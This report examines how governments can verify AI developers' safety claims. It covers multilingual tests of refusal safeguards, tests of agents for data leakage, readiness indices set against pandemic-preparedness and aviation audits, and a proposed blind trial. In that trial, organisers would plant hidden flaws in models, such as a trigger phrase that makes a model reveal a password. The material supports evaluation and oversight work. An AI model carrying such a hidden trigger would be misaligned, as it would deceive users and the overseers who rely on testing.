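A second exercise, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity part and a multilingual part, in which members tested how well two openly available models refused harmful requests in English and nine other languages, including French, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. The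 reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers also varied, so people had to check the answers.

In July 2025, the same nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part. Because the methods for testing agents were so new, the participants concentrated on those methods and did not try to rank models.

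*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a follow-up test by Singapore and South Korea. They examined whether AI agents could do ordinary office work, such as customer service or personnel tasks, without leaking sensitive data. The paper notes that human and automated graders may disagree about whether an agent leaked data because they interpret the task and its context differently. For example, if an agent includes an employee's salary in an email to her manager, one grader might count it as a leak and another as a helpful detail.

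Joint exercises can make results look more independent than they are. Suppose three institutes each design a test with a 60% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If the institutes run the same tasks with the same tools, they may all miss it for the same reason, and the chance stays close to 40%. Repeating the same test is still a good way to find out whether a result depends on one laboratory's settings.

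A member can also take part in a joint exercise without being able to test a model itself, for example by helping with translation while another institute designs the tasks and runs the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore records whether each institute designed the test, whether and how it ran models, and what access it used. The study found no joint exercise after July 2025, so by December 2026 the network's latest shared results were nearly a year and a half old.

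### Countries with no testing body

Most countries have no body that can test a frontier model and no prospect of creating one soon. The World Internet Conference wants more of them to have access to testing tools, standard methods and case studies. Meanwhile, they have several options, which they can combine.

| Option | What the country gains | What it still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Read other governments' published tests | Expert findings at almost no cost | Anything the testers withheld or didn't examine |
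| Join joint exercises | Results in its own languages, and practice for its staff | What unreleased models can do |
| Test openly available models | Its own evidence, without a developer's permission | Much about the leading closed models |
| Require an outside audit before a model goes on sale | A full report, if the law demands one | Whether the audit was any good, unless it has some engineers |
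| Share a testing unit with its neighbours | Independent tests at a fraction of the cost | Answers to its own questions, if the unit has other priorities |

A small country probably can't realistically require an audit, because a developer might choose not to sell there. A unit shared between countries gives them more bargaining power, as the EU's does, but it requires more political integration than most regions have.

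Foreign tests are most useful for checking claims about what a model can't do. When AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network, the finding applied as much in Kenya as in Britain, since a model's underlying abilities don't depend on who tests it. A Kenyan official could use the finding to warn banks and hospitals, though she would have to judge how their defences compare with those of AISI's network.

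Claims about safeguards are harder to transfer. AISI tested a model without its cyber safeguards, so the Kenyan official can't learn from the result whether the public version would refuse a request in Kiswahili. The multilingual exercise showed that safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in others, but it covered two older models, not the ones people now use.

A country without a testing body could check this part itself. If native speakers wrote 300 varied requests and the public version gave usable help with none of them, the true failure rate for requests of that kind would probably be below 1%. The test would take a few weeks, an account that the developer wouldn't suspend, and somebody who could judge whether an answer was dangerous. It would not stop a skilled attacker, but it would give the country evidence that perhaps neither the developer nor a foreign institute has collected.

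Countries that rely on foreign tests also depend on the testers' governments. Officials choose which models to examine and may keep their most worrying findings secret. In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. That request would have affected every country that relies on AISI's reports, and none of those countries had any say in it.

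## Do high scores go with the ability to verify, and how could it be measured?

If readiness scores showed which countries can verify a safety claim, high-scoring countries would tend to have published tests of frontier models, or at least have the power to demand access to the models. The table compares scores from the Government AI Readiness Index 2025 with each country's published tests and access powers. It covers the four countries with a perfect Policy Capacity score, Ireland because it has the highest Governance score, and three countries with notable testers or powers. "None known" means only that there is no public record of a test or power.

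| Country | Overall rank | Policy Capacity | Governance | Has a public body published tests of frontier models? | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 92.50 | 82.50 | Yes, of Chinese models | No federal law for it |
| Britain | 3 | 100 | 92.27 | Yes | No |
| South Korea | 5 | 96.00 | 90.73 | In joint exercises | To documents and premises, but not clearly to the model |
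| China | 8 | 92.50 | 91.14 | Yes, a state-backed laboratory | Yes, for public services, mainly to check content |
| Australia | 9 | 100 | 79.04 | In joint exercises | None known |
| Ireland | 17 | 88.50 | 94.57 | None known | Through the EU's AI Office |
| Serbia | 40 | 100 | 78.64 | None known | None known |
| Egypt | 52 | 100 | 67.50 | None known | None known |

The overall rank gives some indication of whether a country does its own testing. The three countries that have published their own tests rank first, third and eighth. This is probably because half of the index measures infrastructure and industry, and countries with a large AI industry have more engineers to hire and more reason to test. The rank is a much weaker guide to legal power, since the United States and Britain have no law that compels access.

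Policy Capacity doesn't distinguish the three countries with their own tests, which average 95.0 on it, from the other five, which average 96.9. The comparison is biased against the pillar because the table deliberately includes every country with a perfect score. In the corrected tables from Iida and colleagues, only Australia, Britain, Egypt and Serbia score 100, out of 195 countries. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reported Egypt's perfect score from the December 2025 edition, and the January correction didn't change it.

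The pillar measures planning. Egypt's score of 100 seems fair, because it published the second edition of its AI strategy in early 2025, with targets of more than 250 AI companies and 30,000 AI professionals by 2030. Britain also scores 100, but it has an institute of about 200 people that has used unreleased models to break into simulated networks, a difference the scores don't show.

Eight hand-picked countries can't establish a general rule, and the index was built for another purpose. But a larger sample shows a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Its tiers can give a country credit for developers' own tests, so public bodies may be weaker than the results suggest.

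### How a preparedness index fared against Covid-19

Nobody has been able to compare AI readiness scores with how countries cope in a serious AI emergency. Public health researchers have made the equivalent comparison for Covid-19, which began at about the time the Global Health Security (GHS) Index was first published in October 2019. The index scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks.

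*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that in the first months of the pandemic, countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security index tended to have slightly more deaths per million people (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO). The two measures correlated closely with each other (0.82) even though neither predicted fewer deaths, which shows that agreement between indices is poor evidence that either predicts outcomes.

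Some of this apparent link arose because well-prepared countries count deaths more completely and tend to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected first for uncounted deaths and then also for age. At 300 days after a country's first reported case, a 10% higher GHS score went with a 3% higher reported death rate. The same difference in score went with a 7% lower death rate after the first correction and a 10% lower rate after both. Only the last result was borderline statistically significant.

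The correlation between scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

The best-known defence of the index is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023). They used the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's modelled estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) for 183 countries. To adjust for age, they divided each country's figure by the number of deaths expected from its age structure if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate. The correlation with the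 GHS score was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, and the negative relationship held when they took income into account.

The GHS Index website said this showed that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 is too weak to support that wording. If both measures followed a normal distribution, only about 63% of countries with above-average scores would have below-average mortality. The United States had the highest score of any country but came 41st out of 57 high-income countries. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations behind the index, but the researchers also reported that the relationship disappeared when they used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*.

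Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion with data from the same modelling institute. They examined infection rates and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries, and adjusted for more background factors, such as air pollution, smoking and body weight. None of the preparedness indices had a meaningful association with either outcome, but countries whose people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections. Whether the index looks useful therefore seems to depend on the choice of outcome and adjustments.

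*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, may explain much of the disagreement. Across all the countries, higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Preparedness may still have helped, because dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, but the result suggests that the score mainly separated rich, well-run countries from poorer ones. The details of Ledesma and colleagues' results fit this reading, since mortality correlated much more strongly with general government effectiveness (−0.60) than with the quality of laboratory systems (−0.10).

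AI readiness scores may well have the same strengths and limits as the GHS Index. They can probably separate governments with many resources from those with few, but a legislator in a rich country wants to know how her regulator compares with those of similar countries, and the GHS Index was weakest at that comparison. The counting problem would also recur, because a regulator that tests many models will report more dangerous abilities than one that tests none. A simple comparison of reported problems would therefore make the better regulator look worse.

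### How WHO inspects medicines regulators

An alternative is to inspect the regulator itself. WHO began doing this in 1997 for vaccines, because a country that imports a vaccine often depends on the regulator in the country that makes it. WHO's current method, the Global Benchmarking Tool, covers the overall regulatory system and eight functions, such as approving products, inspecting factories, testing samples in a laboratory and overseeing clinical trials.

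*The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020) describes how WHO assesses a regulator. WHO first visits the regulator, which then assesses itself. WHO checks the self-assessment and sends an international team to carry out a formal assessment. The regulator gets a plan for fixing its weaknesses. In some cases the assessors also watch its inspectors carry out an inspection, which tests their ability more directly than reading the inspection manual does.

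The assessors rate 268 detailed items on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". These ratings determine each function's maturity level from 1 to 4, where 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. The lowest function sets the overall level, so excellent paperwork can't make up for a laboratory that doesn't work. A regulator with eight functions at level 3 and one at level 2 would average 2.9, but WHO puts it at level 2.

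Tanzania shows that the process can lead to changes. WHO evaluated its regulators in 2018 and required several adjustments. In the final assessment that year, Tanzania became the first African country with a confirmed level 3. The assessors left out one function, checking individual vaccine batches before release, because the evaluation covered only medicines and imported vaccines.

To get WHO's full endorsement as a "WHO-listed authority", a regulator must reach level 3 and then pass a separate evaluation of its performance, according to Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*. WHO evidently doesn't assume that a well-organised regulator also performs well. Its 272-page *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities* explains how to evaluate performance for each function.

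The method is slow and depends on countries asking for it. By the end of 2019, WHO had formally assessed 26 countries and helped another 54 assess themselves. Its estimate that only 50 of its 194 member states had mature regulators therefore relied partly on older assessments. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, who include WHO staff, describe the tool but do not test whether a higher level leads to safer medicines.

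Regulators with a strong reputation can get a lighter check. WHO's *Performance Evaluation Summary Report* on Britain's medicines regulator describes an "abridged" evaluation between April and June 2025. WHO reviewed the agency's self-assessment remotely and held three virtual meetings with its staff. It used none of its tools for directly observing performance because it judged that it already had enough evidence from other sources, such as its own checks of products the agency had approved. This saves money and is sensible for a regulator with decades of results. No AI regulator has a comparable record, so reputation would be a poor reason to let one skip the practical test.

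### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has run compulsory audits of its member states since 1999. A state first answers questionnaires and assesses itself. Auditors then visit and ask for evidence, and the state draws up a plan to correct the problems they find. ICAO monitors progress and may send another mission.

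The auditors work through several hundred standard questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The main score, called effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

ICAO also reports results for eight "critical elements". Five cover what a state has set up: basic law, detailed regulations, an organisation, qualified technical staff, and guidance and tools. The other three cover what the authority does: licensing, surveillance and solving safety problems. The breakdown is useful because the total can hide a failure. Suppose 60 of 100 questions concern what a state has set up and 40 concern what it does. A state that passes all 60 but only 10 of the other 40 scores 70%, and only the breakdown shows that its inspectors do little. Qualified staff is regularly among the weakest elements worldwide, so the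 shortage of people who can check a company's work isn't unique to AI.

ICAO can also issue a public warning, a "significant safety concern", when an authority lets operators fly without meeting minimum standards. This warning can have consequences that a low rank in a readiness index does not. After Thailand received one in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the Thai authorities had to recertify their international airlines before ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

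But the audits can be years apart, so a country's score can remain published after the staff who earned it have left. The audits also examine the oversight system rather than each decision. The United States scored well in its 2007 audit, but a decade later its aviation authority certified the 737 MAX when key officials didn't know how much Boeing had changed MCAS.

### Six things to score separately

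The measure proposed below is new, though it borrows from both systems. Nobody has tried it, and its thresholds are judgments that might change with experience. It scores a named public body instead of a country, and apart from legal powers it counts only what has happened in the past two years.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | None | Documents and test data | Also the model, including a version without safeguards |
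| Access obtained | Public versions only | An unreleased version, or one without safeguards | The same for at least 20 working days, with the developer's test records |
| Staff | Nobody who has run a test of a model | One to nine people who have | Ten or more |
| Developer's test re-run | None | Part of one | A complete one, with any differences explained |
| Independent test completed | None | One that another body designed | One that the body designed and ran itself |
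| Decision changed by a result | None | The developer made a change voluntarily | An authority ordered a change, or delayed or restricted a release |

In the cyber case, a score of 2 for re-running a test would require the body to have repeated the same fifty attempts on a developer's model and explained why its count differed from the developer's. A 2 for an independent test would require it to have built its own network and attacked it. Each item needs evidence an assessor can inspect, such as logs, contracts or the test software. The assessor would also interview staff about tests they had run, because job titles are easy to change.

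A regulator whose developers all make accurate claims may never have a reason to change anything, so scoring it 0 on the last item would be unfair. If a regulator has completed tests and none of them gave cause for action, the entry should read "no occasion" instead of 0.

On the public record, Britain's AI Security Institute would score 0 for power and 2 for an independent test. The EU's AI Office would score 2 for power. Its part in joint exercises would give it at most 1 for a test, unless it has run an evaluation without announcing it.

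### A blind trial

These six items show whether a body has done the work, but not how well. A blind trial could measure that. Medical laboratories already do something similar in external quality assurance schemes, where an organiser sends each laboratory samples whose contents only the organiser knows. In its report, WHO praises the British medicines regulator's laboratory for taking part in these schemes.

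For AI, an organiser would take an openly available model and plant a flaw in it, for example by training it to reveal a password whenever a request contains an unusual combination of words. Several testing bodies would get the same model, access and three weeks to test it. None would know whether the model had a flaw or what it was.

Testing with one model would give only a yes or a no for each body, so the organiser should send several, perhaps eight with different flaws, ranging from easy to very hard to find, and four with none. Without the clean models, a body could find every flaw by declaring every model dangerous. A body that guessed by tossing a coin for each model would have less than a 1% chance of finding at least six of the eight flaws without a false alarm.

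The trial would also estimate how likely regulators' tests are to reveal an ability that a model has, which regulators currently don't know. A body that finds six of eight planted flaws has an estimated detection rate of 75%. If a model was thought to have a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and this body tested it and found nothing, that chance would fall to about 10%. If the body had found only two of the eight planted flaws, the chance would fall only to about 24%. These figures assume that real abilities are about as hard to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic, since a flaw that somebody designed can be easier to recognise than one that emerged in training.

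### Two countries with the same rank

Two invented countries, Norvia and Selland, share 30th place in a readiness index. Norvia has a thorough AI law and a respected strategy. Selland has a thin law but excellent digital services, and its small testing institute works with developers by agreement.

| Item | Norvia | Selland |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | 2 | 0 |
| Access obtained | 0 | 1 |
| Staff | 1 | 2 |
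| Developer's test re-run | 0 | 2 |
| Independent test completed | 0 | 2 |
| Decision changed by a result | 0 | 1 |
| Blind trial: flaws found | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Blind trial: false alarms | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

If the developer in the cyber case sent both countries its forty-page report, Norvia could order the developer to hand over the model but would probably learn little from it. Selland could find out whether the 4% success rate was an underestimate, but only if the developer agreed to cooperate. Norvia's government should spend its next million on engineers, while Selland's should ask parliament for a law, but their shared rank doesn't reveal these different needs.

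Adding up the six items would give Norvia 3 points out of 12 and Selland 8, which suggests that Selland is far ahead. WHO's rule, under which the weakest area sets the level, would give both countries 0. Both results are partly right, because Selland knows much more about models but neither country can verify the claims of a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. It seems better to publish the whole profile without a total, even though journalists would probably calculate one.

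The blind trial's result is also uncertain because the trial used only eight flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 35% to 97% for Selland and from 3% to 65% for Norvia. If both bodies had a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. If Selland had found 18 of 24 flaws after three annual rounds and Norvia had found six, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

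### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Scoring most countries would take an afternoon, because they have no body that tests frontier models and would get 0 on nearly everything. The measure would add little for these countries, and a broad readiness index would remain more useful. The blind trial is the expensive part. If ten bodies each assigned three people for three weeks, and six engineers spent three months preparing the models, the trial would take 168 person-weeks. At $5,000 a week, that is about $840,000 excluding computing costs, which is less than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a single company audit at their second level.

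Secrecy is a harder problem, because a testing body may have promised a developer not to reveal what access it had, and may have good security reasons not to publish what it found. Assessors could inspect the evidence in confidence and publish only the score and the date. Medicines regulation offers a precedent, as the benchmarking manual from WHO (2023) includes a confidentiality agreement between WHO and the regulator. The blind trial would cause fewer difficulties, because the planted flaws can be harmless and the organiser can publish them afterwards. But harmless flaws would not show whether a body can test for skills that depend on classified knowledge, such as a state's methods of attack.

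Publishing a score gives the bodies being assessed a reason to game it. A body could re-run the easiest test a developer has, hire ten contractors for the week of the assessment, or ask for a trivial change to a model so that it could report that a decision had changed. Assessors could reduce this by choosing at random which test to examine and checking two years of payroll records. The organiser of the blind trial would need new kinds of flaw every year, because the bodies would otherwise learn to look for the previous year's. Developers could also help their home country's institute by giving it easy access just before an assessment, which would be difficult to prevent.

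Governments might also put pressure on the assessors, as they did with the World Bank's Doing Business report. The WHO manual has rules on conflicts of interest and a process for appeals, and an AI equivalent would need both. The institutes' international network has the expertise to organise the trial, but its members would be marking each other's work. A university or a standards body could instead prepare the models, keep the answers, and publish every participant's results at the same time so that none could withdraw after seeing its own.

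The blind trial would also check the other scores. If bodies with more engineers, deeper access or more completed tests didn't find more of the planted flaws over several rounds, those items would be measuring the wrong things, and the compilers could change them. The GHS Index had no such check until the pandemic.
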